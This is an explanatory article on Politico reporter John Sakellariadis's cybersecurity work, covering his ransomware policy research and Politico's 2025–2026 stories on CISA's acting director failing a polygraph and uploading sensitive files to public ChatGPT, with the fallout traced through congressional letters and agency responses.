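# John Sakellariadis's Politico reporting on AI and cybersecurity policy

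## From ransomware research to the Politico cybersecurity beat, 2021 to 2025

John Sakellariadis is a journalist who has covered cybersecurity for Politico, the Washington-area political news organisation, since August 2022. His beat includes criminal hackers, foreign spies, the companies they hack and the American agencies that try to stop them. He came to it from research on ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can extort its owner. His best-documented story about artificial intelligence, published in January 2026, reported that the acting head of the US government's cyber defence agency had put sensitive files into the public version of OpenAI's ChatGPT.

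The agency in the ChatGPT story is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure, including energy, telecommunications and healthcare. Leiserson (2025) notes in *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)* that in 2014 Congress gave the Secretary of Homeland Security power to mandate cybersecurity measures on other federal agencies' networks.

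Politico blocks research tools from its site, so this account relies on letters, official statements and other outlets' reporting. These sources are better for establishing what happened on the beat than who at Politico wrote which story. They credit Sakellariadis with almost no reporting on AI or state hackers from before December 2025.

### Before Politico

Sakellariadis studied history and literature at Harvard and then took a master's degree at Columbia, in public policy according to one biography and international affairs according to another. He wrote for Slate, National Review and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, among others, and worked as a policy researcher for the American Enterprise Institute, the Global Cyber Alliance and the International Institute for Strategic Studies. A Fulbright grant then took him to Athens for 2021 and 2022. The grant was for research on the spread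 of ransomware and the international response to it, according to *John Sakellariadis*, a profile from ELIAMEP, the Greek policy institute where he was a junior research fellow.

During that year he interviewed people who deal with ransomware for a living, including threat analysts at security firms such as Trend Micro and Recorded Future, a ransom negotiator, and an online researcher who goes by "pancak3". He used the interviews to write *Behind the rise of ransomware*, a policy brief published on 2 August 2022 by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He started at Politico less than three weeks later.

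### Why ransomware got worse

Extortion by malware goes back to at least 1989, when a biologist named Joseph Popp sent data-encrypting software on floppy disks to people who had attended an AIDS conference. Sakellariadis wanted to explain how such an old crime had become a national problem by 2021, when hackers attacked the fuel carrier Colonial Pipeline. He argues that it became one because criminals changed whom they attacked.

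Before 2016, most ransomware criminals sent their malware to huge, more or less random groups of individual computer users and demanded a non-negotiable sum of between $75 and $750 from each. CryptoLocker, one of the most successful of these campaigns, made $27 million in two months in 2013, although only 30 percent of its victims paid. Its developers had an advantage few rivals could match, since they also controlled one of the world's largest botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and could deliver the malware through it. Because profits depended on reaching many people, there was little reason to write especially destructive code or learn anything about the victims. The most capable criminals stayed in bank fraud, where they could make more money.

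Fraud then became less profitable, as the black-market price of a stolen credit card fell from $25 in 2011 to $6 in 2016 because banks improved their defences and stolen data flooded the market. Around the same time, antivirus companies got better at stopping ransomware on individual machines. Robert McArdle of Trend Micro told Sakellariadis that the gangs responded by seeking administrator privileges inside an organisation's network to switch those defences off. Once they found how easy that was, they could encrypt thousands of machines at once from the middle of the network. Sakellariadis presents this last step as McArdle's speculation and says that what happened in these years remains unclear. The order of events is more certain. SamSam, the first group to attack only chosen organisations, appeared in the winter of 2015. By 2018 businesses accounted for 81 percent of ransomware attacks.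 Between July 2017 and April 2019, three established criminal operations launched the targeted strains BitPaymer, Ryuk and REvil.

The growth of ransomware then looked much like that of an ordinary industry. Some criminals specialised in breaking into companies and selling the access, with listings that advertised the victim's revenue. Others rented out the ransomware. A core group maintained the software while "affiliates" carried out the attacks and took on more of the legal risk. One member of REvil said the gang had sixty affiliates at one point. Leaked messages from another gang, Conti, showed that it had between 65 and 100 salaried employees, twice-monthly pay, holiday policies and a human resources department.

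The average ransom payment rose from under $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to nearly $240,000 two years later, according to Coveware, a firm that responds to ransomware incidents. Victims had become larger, and gangs had begun threatening to publish stolen files as well as locking them. The Maze group introduced this tactic in November 2019, and it featured in roughly 70 percent of attacks by the end of 2021. But most of the negotiators and insurers whom Sakellariadis interviewed thought the leak threat mattered less than it seemed. Being unable to operate hurt victims most, which made hospitals appealing targets because they can't wait for their systems to be restored. Gangs had also learned to read a company's financial and insurance records to find out how much it could pay before naming a price.

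The research is weakest in measuring the overall market. The Atlantic Council brief cites an estimate from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, that ransomware addresses received less than $25 million in 2016 and about $692 million in 2020. But it also cites an FBI figure of $209 million for the first three months of 2016 alone, and a description of ransomware as a $1 billion industry by that year. These figures can't all measure the same thing. The Chainalysis estimates probably reflect a real rise, since the same firm produced both and Coveware's payment data also suggest an increase, but readers can't tell from these numbers how big the problem was in any given year. Sakellariadis concedes that the counts are too low, and he based his first recommendation on this gap in the data.

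### Why it persists, and what he proposed

Three conditions keep ransomware going, in Sakellariadis's account, and all of them are older than the targeted attack.

One is that many of the gangs operate from countries that can't or won't prosecute them, Russia above all. Chainalysis estimated that 74 percent of ransomware revenue in 2021 went to groups probably linked to Russia, and the invasion of Ukraine had made Russian help even less likely. Gangs also keep splitting, merging and buying services from one another, which makes it hard to establish who was behind an attack even where the police are willing to act.

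Cryptocurrency lets a ransomware victim send a large sum across borders under a pseudonym, which no bank would knowingly arrange. Sakellariadis was doubtful that stricter rules for cryptocurrency exchanges would cut off the money, though many people hoped they would. Large exchanges had once handled 60 to 80 percent of Bitcoin cash-outs by known bad actors. When those exchanges tightened their checks, criminals moved to unlicensed exchanges and private brokers, and ransomware profits kept growing. Blocking a payment in transit may also mean the victim never gets the key to the locked files.

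Sakellariadis thought the government had most to gain from improving victims' own defences. In a survey of three thousand small businesses in the United States and Britain, 43 percent had no cyber defence plan and 20 percent had no protective software. Coveware found that 55 percent of attacks on businesses in 2021 hit companies with fewer than a hundred employees. Such companies often can't afford a security specialist, and software vendors charge them extra for basic protections like single sign-on. The vendors aren't liable when a flaw in their product lets an attacker in. As a result, companies put off the work, which costs more the longer they wait.

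Sakellariadis asked Congress for two kinds of tax relief. One would reward small and medium-sized organisations for adopting basic measures: backups, an incident response plan, and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for remote access to administrative systems. The other would give them a credit for hiring or keeping staff with cybersecurity skills. He cites research in which even partial use of multifactor authentication made victims 12.5 percent less likely to pay a ransom, while victims who could recover their data were 19.7 percent less likely to pay. These figures are useful, but they cover only organisations that criminals had already hit, so they don't show how many attacks the measures would prevent. A tax credit is also an odd way to help public schools and non-profit hospitals, which pay little or no income tax and which he lists among the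 most vulnerable targets.

The proposal that bears most on CISA would require every US organisation that paid a ransom to tell the agency within 72 hours, giving the amount, the date, the sending and receiving cryptocurrency addresses, and its own size and industry. CISA would pass anonymised reports to the FBI and publish the figures each quarter, and no regulator could use a report against the victim. Congress had just passed a narrower law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires reports only from organisations in critical infrastructure sectors. According to one CISA estimate, the government was learning of a quarter of all ransomware attacks.

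Sakellariadis answers the objection that companies would ignore such a rule by arguing that lawyers can't dispute whether a ransom payment happened, as they can with a data breach. But a company that pays quietly in cryptocurrency may go undetected, however clear its duty is. He relies on legal protection and the tax incentives to persuade most firms to comply. The rule still seems the strongest of his proposals, because without it there is no way to tell whether the others work.

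### On the beat

Roush (2022), in *Politico hires Sakellariadis to cover cybersecurity* on the trade site Talking Biz News, gave Monday 22 August as his first day. Independent sources don't confirm what part Sakellariadis had in Politico's daily cybersecurity newsletter. Dana Nickel was its anchor by March 2025, as Roush (2025) reported in *Politico taps Nickel to cover cybersecurity*.

Much of the policy argument in his first year there concerned the cloud, computing that customers rent in other companies' data centres. In March 2023, the Biden administration published a National Cybersecurity Strategy that called for minimum security standards and promised to look for gaps in the government's authority over cloud companies. Greenberg (2023) wrote in *Biden administration sees dangers in cloud, but users must protect perimeters* that officials worried an attacker could reach both public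 and private services through a handful of providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took about two-thirds of the sector's infrastructure revenue. Marc Rogers, a security executive who hacks systems for the companies that own them, told NPR that putting a million customers in one place creates "a basket of golden eggs". Customers also can't inspect how providers have built their systems.

The industry replied that the big cloud providers are better at security than almost all of their customers. Yinuo Geng made a more careful version of this case in *Why a Critical Infrastructure Designation for Cloud Won't Enhance Security*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Several of the best-known cloud leaks happened because customers had set up their storage wrongly, so Geng wanted clearer contracts and better user training instead of a new regulatory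 category for providers. This argument is persuasive about leaks, but it does little to address the administration's other fear, that a failure at a provider could take down every customer at once, whatever their settings. Geng relies on competition to make providers recover quickly, which may be too much to expect when three firms dominate the market.

The most contentious part of the plan would have made cloud companies verify their customers' identities, much as banks must, to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. Officials pushed it forward over objections from Amazon and others, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan for improved cloud security*. Chris Doman of Cado Security told Greenberg that the checks might drive attackers to services that are harder for police to reach. Sakellariadis had described roughly the same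 thing happening with cryptocurrency exchanges.

AI policy entered the dispute when the Commerce Department formally proposed the identity rule in January 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule was needed to keep China and other unwanted users from training AI models on American cloud services, according to Nover in *Enter the cloud wars*. The United States already restricted exports of advanced chips, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in an American data centre. President Biden's executive order on AI extended the identity checks to foreign resellers of US cloud services. Tech Policy Press' *Cloud Wars* questioned how well the checks would work, because comparable compliance programmes have a false positive rate of 95 to 98 percent and developers might one day train models across many scattered devices without needing a large cloud.

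Ransomware returned to the centre of the beat in February 2024, when criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company whose systems thousands of healthcare providers and pharmacies relied on. *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025) reports that the attack exposed the health information of 100 million people, disrupted care across the country and cost $2.4 billion to respond to. *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* gives a later count of nearly 195 million patients.

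The attack closely fits Sakellariadis's 2022 argument that gangs look for victims who can't tolerate downtime. The company was an excellent target because so many pharmacies and doctors depend on it. His remedies fit the attack less well. They were for small organisations with poor security, but a small practice that had made all its backups and turned on multifactor authentication could still have been cut off when its supplier went down. He had noted in passing that organisations depend on a complex web of suppliers who carry no liability, but none of his three recommendations addressed this.

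In August 2025 Politico broke the news that hackers had got into the federal courts' electronic filing system, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* acknowledged. The system holds routine filings, sealed indictments and information about cooperating witnesses, and intruders had been breaching it since at least 2020. Press reports suggested the Russian government was responsible. Leiserson, a policy executive at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, credits Politico's reporting without naming a reporter. He uses its detail that the intruders grew bolder about how much they took to explain how the courts came to tolerate the breaches. In 2020 the known losses were small, and removing the hackers would probably have meant shutting down a system that every federal court needs. Officials seem to have chosen to monitor the intruders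 and build a replacement gradually, a decision that looked poor by 2025.

Leiserson also criticized the judiciary's silence. When two judges testified to Congress in June 2025, the judiciary already knew of the latest theft, but the judges said publicly only that they had given congressional leaders a classified briefing in May. He thought the most likely reason was fear of damaging confidence in the courts, and warned that concealment could damage it more once the story came out. Since 2014, DHS has had the power to impose security measures on other federal agencies, but no office has similar power over the courts, each of which has long had discretion over its own systems. Leiserson suggested that Congress consider giving similar power to the chief information officer at the courts' central administrative office.

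## The reports on CISA's acting director, December 2025 and January 2026

On 21 December 2025, Sakellariadis reported in Politico that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of CISA, had failed a polygraph test while seeking access to restricted intelligence, and that DHS had then suspended staff who arranged the test. Politico published the story about ChatGPT five weeks later.

Gottumukkala ran South Dakota's state technology bureau before DHS Secretary Kristi Noem appointed him deputy director of CISA in May 2025. He took charge that month and stayed in charge because Senator Rick Scott of Florida blocked Sean Plankey, President Trump's nominee for the permanent job, according to TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). CISA's headcount fell from 3,387 just before Trump's inauguration to 2,389 in mid-December 2025, according to a chart described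 in CyberScoop's *Lawmakers probe CISA leader over staffing decisions* (2026).

### The polygraph

Sakellariadis based the December story on interviews with eight current and four former cybersecurity officials, some of them Trump appointees. Politico withheld all twelve names because the officials feared retaliation. Fox News retold the story in detail the same week.

A US spy agency had shared some of its most sensitive intelligence with CISA through a controlled access program, which restricts material to specially approved people. The spy agency let people at CISA read it only if they needed the information for their work and passed a counterintelligence polygraph. Most CISA employees never take a polygraph, since the agency is civilian and few of its jobs involve material this secret.

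Mid-level staff signed a first request for Gottumukkala's access in early June. A senior official turned it down, finding no urgent need and noting that the previous deputy director had never looked at the programme. In late June CISA put that official on leave for unrelated reasons. Gottumukkala signed a second request himself, and the agency approved it in early July. Staff had told him that the material wasn't essential to his job and that less highly classified versions were available, but he kept pressing for access, even if it meant taking the test. He took it in the last week of July and failed, according to five current officials and one former official.

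A failed polygraph is weak evidence. The officials told Politico that they couldn't say why Gottumukkala failed, and that anxiety or a technical error can produce the same result. American courts generally don't admit polygraph results. The treatment of the staff is more serious, and it is better documented because Politico obtained copies of the letters they received. On 1 August Michael Boyajian, then DHS's acting chief security officer, suspended their access to classified information. He wrote that they "may have participated in providing false information to the acting head" of CISA about whether he needed a polygraph. A second letter, dated 4 August, put them on paid leave during an investigation.

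DHS replied that Gottumukkala "did not fail a sanctioned polygraph test". Its spokesperson, Tricia McLaughlin, told Fox News that staff had coordinated an "unsanctioned" test and misled the agency's incoming leadership. She gave the same account to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025). It's a carefully worded reply. McLaughlin confirmed that a test took place, that CISA staff arranged it and that they were on leave as a result. She denied that the test had proper authority, which isn't the same as denying that he failed it. (TechRepublic later attributed the failure itself to DHS, which goes further than McLaughlin did.)

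The main disagreement is over whether the polygraph was required. The officials' version seems more plausible. If the spy agency set the condition, CISA staff could not waive it, and Gottumukkala's signature on the second request suggests he knew roughly what he was asking for. DHS could have answered this by explaining who should have authorized the test or what false statement the staff had made, but McLaughlin's statement did neither. Someone may still have described the requirement to Gottumukkala badly.

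A month later, the trade publication Nextgov/FCW verified the failed polygraph with people familiar with it, according to Government Executive's *Democrats press CISA’s acting chief over major staffing cuts* (2026). This partly corroborates Politico's report, though some of these people may also have been Politico's sources.

At a House Homeland Security Committee hearing on 21 January 2026, Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Gottumukkala whether he had failed the test. "I do not accept the premise of that characterization," he replied, adding that he wouldn't discuss test outcomes or clearance matters in an open session. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported this as a denial that he had failed. CyberScoop reported only that he rejected the premise and wanted to give any answer behind closed doors. CyberScoop's more cautious reading is better. If Gottumukkala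 had passed, he could have said so, although an official who took secrecy rules seriously might have refused to discuss either result. In MeriTalk's version of the quotation, he also mentioned DHS "adjudication processes" that were still under way, but it isn't clear whether he meant the cases against the staff or a review of his own clearance.

Accounts also differ on whom DHS suspended. Fox News and Axios both gave Politico's figure as at least six career staff. Thompson, Himes and Swalwell (2025), a letter from three senior House Democrats to Noem two days after the story, gives the number as six. Walkinshaw (2026), a letter from five House Democrats to two inspectors general, lists at least five career staff and one contractor. These may well be the same six people, with one described differently. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph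 exam* (2026) reports that DHS had investigated and cleared seven staffers by March.

Walkinshaw and his co-signers wrote that Gottumukkala had failed two polygraphs, citing Sakellariadis's December story. Fox News and Thompson's group, working from the same story, described one failed test. The two Democratic letters, both signed by Eric Swalwell, also conflict on whether Gottumukkala should have had access. Thompson and colleagues told Noem that he had persistently sought information he didn't need, while Walkinshaw's group wrote that he had a "bona fide need" for it as acting director.

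### The ChatGPT story

In the weeks between the two stories, Politico broke other news about Gottumukkala, including that he had tried to remove Robert Costello, CISA's chief information officer, and that other political appointees had stopped him. Government Executive credits the Costello story to Politico without naming a reporter. Grassley (2026), a letter to Gottumukkala from the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, credits the ChatGPT story of 27 January to Sakellariadis. That story is the only one from 2026 on agencies' use of AI that the available letters and press coverage credit to him by name.

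The story depends on DHS's rules for AI tools, which had changed sharply just as Gottumukkala arrived. In October 2023 the department's chief information officer, Eric Hysen, signed a memo that encouraged staff to use approved commercial tools, including ChatGPT. FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance* reported that staff could use them only with open-source information, meaning material already available to the public. In December 2024 DHS added DHSChat, an internal chatbot for information that wasn't public. *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024) announced that it was open to about 19,000 headquarters employees and some users in ten of the department's agencies.

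In May 2025 officials abruptly cut off access to all commercial AI tools. According to InnovationAus' version of the story, *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*, two unnamed people told Reuters that DHS suspected workers of using the tools improperly with sensitive data. The following month the Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, told its members to immediately stop using such tools for work and cancel any subscriptions.

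Shortly after he arrived in May, Gottumukkala asked for permission to use ChatGPT, three of Sakellariadis's sources said. The request went to the office of the chief information officer, the post Costello held, according to Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*. One official complained that he had "forced CISA's hand" and then abused the access. CISA later said it had also granted exceptions to some other employees, which makes his look less like a personal favour, though it doesn't show how hard he pushed for it.

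He then uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. None were classified, but some were marked "for official use only", which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses for sensitive but unclassified material. The department's *Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2004) sets out the basic rules. People can read such material without a security clearance, but only if they need it for their official duties. Staff may not post it on a public website or send it to a personal email account, and any computer system that stores it must meet federal and DHS security standards.

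The marking alone is a poor guide to how much harm a leak could do. Any DHS employee or contractor can apply it, and the categories it covers range from weaknesses in the department's computer systems to information that someone could sell for profit. Contracting files might contain little of interest, or they might contain prices and plans that would be useful to a bidder. Specialists had raised a similar concern in the Reuters story about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, warning that feeding it government data could give Musk valuable non-public information about federal contracts. Nobody outside the government can tell how serious Gottumukkala's case was without a list of what he uploaded.

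CISA's security sensors detected the uploads in August and triggered several automated warnings meant to stop staff from losing or mishandling government data. One official said there were several in the first week of the month alone. The polygraph staff received their letters that same week.

Senior DHS officials then assessed whether the uploads had done any damage or broken department policy. According to two of the sources, Gottumukkala met with them to review what he had put into ChatGPT. Joseph Mazzara, then the department's acting general counsel, and Antoine McCord, its chief information officer, helped assess the possible harm. Gottumukkala also met with Costello and with CISA's chief counsel, Spencer Fisher, to discuss how to handle official-use-only material properly. TechRepublic reported that DHS policy says the department should investigate such exposures and decide whether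 to discipline anyone, with penalties ranging from retraining to the loss of a clearance. Sakellariadis's sources didn't say what the review concluded.

Politico's whole account of the uploads and the review comes from four unnamed DHS officials. They were evidently close to events, since they could say who attended which meeting, but at least one of them was plainly angry with Gottumukkala. The coverage of this story mentions no document comparable to the suspension letters behind the December story. Nextgov/FCW confirmed the polygraph, but the coverage mentions no second outlet confirming the uploads. The ChatGPT story is probably right in outline, but readers have to take more of it on trust than they do the December story.

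### CISA's reply

Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, answered that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". She said that he last used it in mid-July 2025 under an authorised temporary exception, and that CISA still blocks ChatGPT for anyone without one. She also said the agency was committed to using AI to modernise government, in line with an executive order from Trump.

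CISA and the four officials agree that DHS blocked ChatGPT by default, that Gottumukkala had an exception, and that he used the tool in the summer of 2025. They disagree about when he stopped. Hansen, a MeriTalk reporter who received CISA's statement directly, pointed out that its mid-July date doesn't fit warnings in the first week of August.

Both dates could be right if the sensors flagged July uploads late, or if someone noticed old warnings only when reviewing the logs in August. But it would be odd for an automated system meant to stop leaks to take more than two weeks to react, and TechRepublic reported that the sensors detected the uploads in August. One side may have the date wrong. The difference matters because CISA called the exception temporary. If it ended in July and the uploads happened in August, Gottumukkala had no permission even to open the tool. DHS hasn't published the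 logs, which would settle the question.

In her reported comments, McCarthy neither confirmed nor denied the most damaging claims in the story: that the acting director had uploaded files marked for official use only, that the uploads had set off warnings, and that DHS had reviewed them. Silence from a press office isn't an admission, especially when security is involved. But she did correct a date, and it would have been natural to correct the central claim too if it was false.

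### What the permission covered

DHSChat and ChatGPT can look almost identical to the user. Boyce, who directed the department's AI Corps, wrote that DHSChat uses the same AI technology as the commercial tools but runs inside a secure environment. DHS set it up so that whatever staff enter stays on federal networks. When staff upload a document to the public version of ChatGPT, it goes to OpenAI, a private company, and DHS can no longer control who sees it or how long the company keeps it.

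Several news reports focused on a more dramatic danger, that ChatGPT might repeat the files to some of its hundreds of millions of other users. Mediaite wrote that the public version allows all uploaded material to be used in responses to them. This makes the risk sound more direct than it is, because OpenAI would first have to train a model on the files, and the model would then have to retain enough of them to reproduce something recognisable. That is unlikely for a few contracting files that appear once among an enormous amount of other text. The transfer to OpenAI is the stronger objection, since it happens on upload, whether or not anyone else sees the contents.

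Gottumukkala also had an alternative in principle, DHSChat. In *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, Murray (2025) told Coast Guard members in June 2025 that DHSChat could accept official-use-only material and up to 20 uploaded documents at a time. This was about a month before CISA says Gottumukkala stopped using ChatGPT. He may have found DHSChat worse for the job, or CISA may have given its staff access on a different schedule. Neither he nor CISA has publicly explained why he needed ChatGPT.

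McCarthy's emphasis on permission doesn't settle much, because an exception to the ChatGPT block only lets a particular person reach the site. It doesn't in itself change the rules on which information that person may share. Under Hysen's 2023 memo, thousands of DHS employees were free to use ChatGPT, but none of them could properly have given it a contracting file marked for official use only. It would be strange if an exception to the much stricter 2025 ban had implicitly allowed more.

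CISA's exception might have let Gottumukkala upload sensitive files under a special arrangement, and McCarthy's phrase "with DHS controls in place" might refer to that arrangement. It might equally refer to the sensors that set off the warnings, in which case the controls recorded the uploads without preventing them. McCarthy didn't say which controls she meant, and the terms of the exception were still not public when Grassley asked for them in February.

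## What Congress and the government did after the reports

In a letter to Noem dated 23 December 2025, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025) demanded a briefing by 9 January on the staff suspensions. Thompson and Swalwell signed it with Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. They also told her to remove any derogatory information about the six employees from their personnel records. They wrote that Noem could surely understand the use of a polygraph in counterintelligence, since her department routinely gave them to its own staff to find out who was talking to journalists.

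As members of the minority party, the three could demand a briefing but could not subpoena anyone to give it. The employees were still on leave in February, according to Walkinshaw.

### Grassley's eight questions

Grassley's letter of 5 February 2026 was harder for the administration to dismiss because he is a Republican committee chairman. He gave Gottumukkala until 19 February to reply.

Grassley first asked him whether each of Politico's allegations was accurate. He asked why Gottumukkala had wanted ChatGPT, what guidance he had received, and how his use compared with the "short-term and limited" use that CISA had described. He requested every document Gottumukkala had uploaded and an unredacted copy of DHS's review. He also wanted to know whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents, and whether Gottumukkala was still using the public version of ChatGPT for government business.

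The documents and the review would resolve much of the disagreement between CISA and Politico's sources. The question about OpenAI is the most practical of the eight, because deletion was the only step that might still have limited the damage.

On 11 February, eight days before his reply was due, Gottumukkala testified before a House appropriations subcommittee about how a DHS shutdown would affect CISA. His written testimony, *Oversight Hearing* (Gottumukkala, 2026), described the agency as "laser-focused" on the mission Congress had given it. Neither CISA nor Grassley appears to have published an answer to the eight questions, and DHS doesn't appear to have released its review.

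Grassley's next letter to CISA makes it look unlikely that he had received anything in private. On 11 June Grassley (2026) wrote to the new acting director, Nick Andersen, about a contractor's employee who had reportedly kept passwords and cloud keys for CISA's systems in a public repository on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. He recalled his February letter in one sentence and mentioned no reply. He still wrote only that the previous acting director "may have exposed" sensitive information, which would be an odd choice of words if he had the documents.

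The GitHub leak looks like the more dangerous of the two, since a working key, unlike most contracting files, lets a stranger into a system. Some of the keys reportedly stayed valid for 48 hours after the repository came down. CISA said it had no indication that the leak had compromised any sensitive data. Grassley's requests included CISA's policies on contractors' use of public cloud platforms. Gottumukkala's case had raised much the same problem, except that the user was the head of the agency.

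Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted Gottumukkala to answer questions in person. In its *CISA Leadership’s ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing*, J.B. Branch called the uploads "a fireable offense" and urged senators to hold a hearing immediately. The group also wrote that CISA had authorised Gottumukkala to upload official-use-only material. CISA itself has not said that much, and the claim, if true, would weaken the case for firing him.

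### Why DHS moved Gottumukkala

Late on Thursday 26 February, DHS reassigned Gottumukkala to its headquarters as director of strategic implementation, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Andersen, who ran CISA's cybersecurity division and had been chief information officer of both the Coast Guard and the Navy, took over as acting director. ABC News was the first to report the news.

Politico's reporting may have led DHS to move Gottumukkala. The move came 30 days after the ChatGPT story and a week after Grassley's deadline. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* listed three unflattering Politico stories as background: the polygraph, the uploads and the attempt to reassign Costello. Senior DHS officials had known about the polygraph and the uploads since the previous summer but left him in charge for about six months, until after the public had learned of both, which is a better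 argument for Politico's influence than the timing alone.

But many people wanted Gottumukkala removed for other reasons. On the day the ChatGPT story appeared, Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) described low morale and weaker ties to private companies after the staff cuts. The day before the reassignment, CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reported similar complaints from both parties and industry. One industry source who used to meet regularly with CISA's top officials could no longer get a response. Another doubted that the agency was ready for a major conflict with China.

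Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, and Mark Amodei, who chairs the appropriations subcommittee for DHS, had repeatedly asked for CISA's reorganisation plans without receiving them. Garbarino told CyberScoop that he didn't think Gottumukkala was lying when he said there was no plan, and that he preferred to think of Gottumukkala as a technical person in a non-technical job.

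CyberScoop's sources had also read Politico's reporting, so their complaints aren't wholly independent of it. Some were more troubled by the polygraph than by ChatGPT. A former national security official from Trump's first administration said that when a leader has security issues, "you should find another place for them to go". DHS reassigned the leader in question a day later.

The Costello dispute may also have contributed to Gottumukkala's removal. He got Costello reassigned on 26 February, only hours before losing his own position. Other political appointees had blocked the reassignment in January, so a second attempt could have exhausted their patience, though no source reports that it did.

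The most direct account of Noem's thinking is Politico's, as summarised in Raw Story's *Noem refused to fire 'asleep at the wheel' ally*. Insiders told Politico that staff had doubted Gottumukkala's competence within weeks of his arrival, and that he had cut major contracts without giving people time to arrange alternatives. They also claimed that Noem put off removing him because she feared it would reflect badly on her while she was under pressure over immigration enforcement. If so, bad publicity may have given her a reason to remove him but also made it more embarrassing to do so. Politico isn't a neutral judge of what its own stories achieved, though.

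DHS gave no hint that the reports influenced Gottumukkala's reassignment. In Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS*, a senior official said he had done "a remarkable job in a thankless task" and that his new post was part of Noem's campaign against waste, fraud and abuse. Departments tend to speak well of people they are moving aside, so the praise is poor evidence about the motive. DHS's decision to keep him at headquarters is better evidence, since keeping him there would be strange if the department had decided he couldn't be trusted with sensitive material.

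Politico's reporting probably hastened a removal that many people already wanted, but no public evidence shows that it was decisive. There's also no good way to separate the effects of the ChatGPT and polygraph stories.

### The suspended staff

The case against the employees continued after Gottumukkala's departure. On 13 March, five House Democrats led by James Walkinshaw of Virginia asked the inspectors general of DHS and the intelligence community to investigate. They understood that Gottumukkala had given the matter to a new unit instead of referring it to an inspector general, an official with some independence from the department's leadership. They asked what justified this, how many people were on leave, and whether the suspensions were illegal retaliation. They also asked whether CISA's chief security officer had told the Office of the Director of National Intelligence about the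 failed test, as the rules require, and whether that office had reviewed Gottumukkala's clearance.

Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers seek watchdog probe into former acting CISA chief’s polygraph failures* (2026) explains the letter's puzzling claim that he had failed two polygraphs. A person familiar with the matter said one of the suspended employees had told House Homeland Security Committee staff about the second test. The employee was in a good position to know but had an obvious interest in the dispute, so the second failure is much less certain than the first.

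The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, sent a House committee its own questions. It asked whether any of the six employees had the authority to order a polygraph or whether they were carrying out senior leaders' decisions. The answer matters to DHS's accusation because it would be hard to blame junior staff for an "unsanctioned" test if their superiors had approved it.

Two department officials told Nextgov/FCW that DHS dropped the investigation in the second half of March and cleared the staff. Politico first reported the news. DHS would say only that the investigation had concluded and that the department had handled the matter internally. Thompson and Swalwell welcomed the decision and noted that they had demanded it three months earlier. But the Senate had also just confirmed a new DHS secretary, Markwayne Mullin, who had less reason than Noem to defend the suspensions.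 Nextgov/FCW couldn't determine whether all the employees would return.

Walkinshaw again called for an independent investigation into who had ordered the suspensions and why, according to MeriTalk's *CISA drops probe into officials over polygraph dispute*. He has a point, because clearing the staff doesn't explain how DHS came to accuse them. Neither inspector general appears to have published a report on the affair.

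### CISA and Anthropic's Mythos model

Andersen took over a depleted agency just as AI models were becoming very good at finding ways into computer systems. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* cited two sources who said CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. This finding didn't come from Sakellariadis's reporting.

Anthropic had decided against releasing Mythos Preview to the public because it could discover and exploit security flaws so quickly. It gave the model to more than 40 companies and organisations, most of which used it to look for weaknesses in their own networks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, also had access. CISA had been briefed on what the model could do but did not have it. Banks and power companies often look to CISA for help deciding which threats to deal with first, and the agency had to depend on others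 to learn what the model could find.

There is little evidence that Gottumukkala was to blame for this. Axios wrote that it was unclear whether the turmoil at CISA had played any role. Gottumukkala had left about two months earlier, and the White House's national cyber director was among the officials negotiating access for civilian agencies, so the outcome didn't depend on CISA alone.

The staff losses probably did more lasting harm. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. Andersen had joined early White House calls about Mythos and similar models but had little influence on the response, one source said. Another described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". Trump's budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs, even as Andersen told employees the agency planned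 to hire over 300 people. Some experts doubted that CISA had protected critical infrastructure well even before the cuts.

CISA, which Axios had reported in April lacked access to Mythos Preview, got full access around the second week of June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The White House still hadn't set clear rules for how the agency should use it. By early July, CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was using Mythos to scan government code for bugs that spies or criminals could exploit, according to a Reuters story that Insurance Journal carried as *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Two of the story's three unnamed sources said the team had already found a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters couldn't establish how serious they were or how much code the team had checked,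 so it's hard to judge how much the work has improved security.

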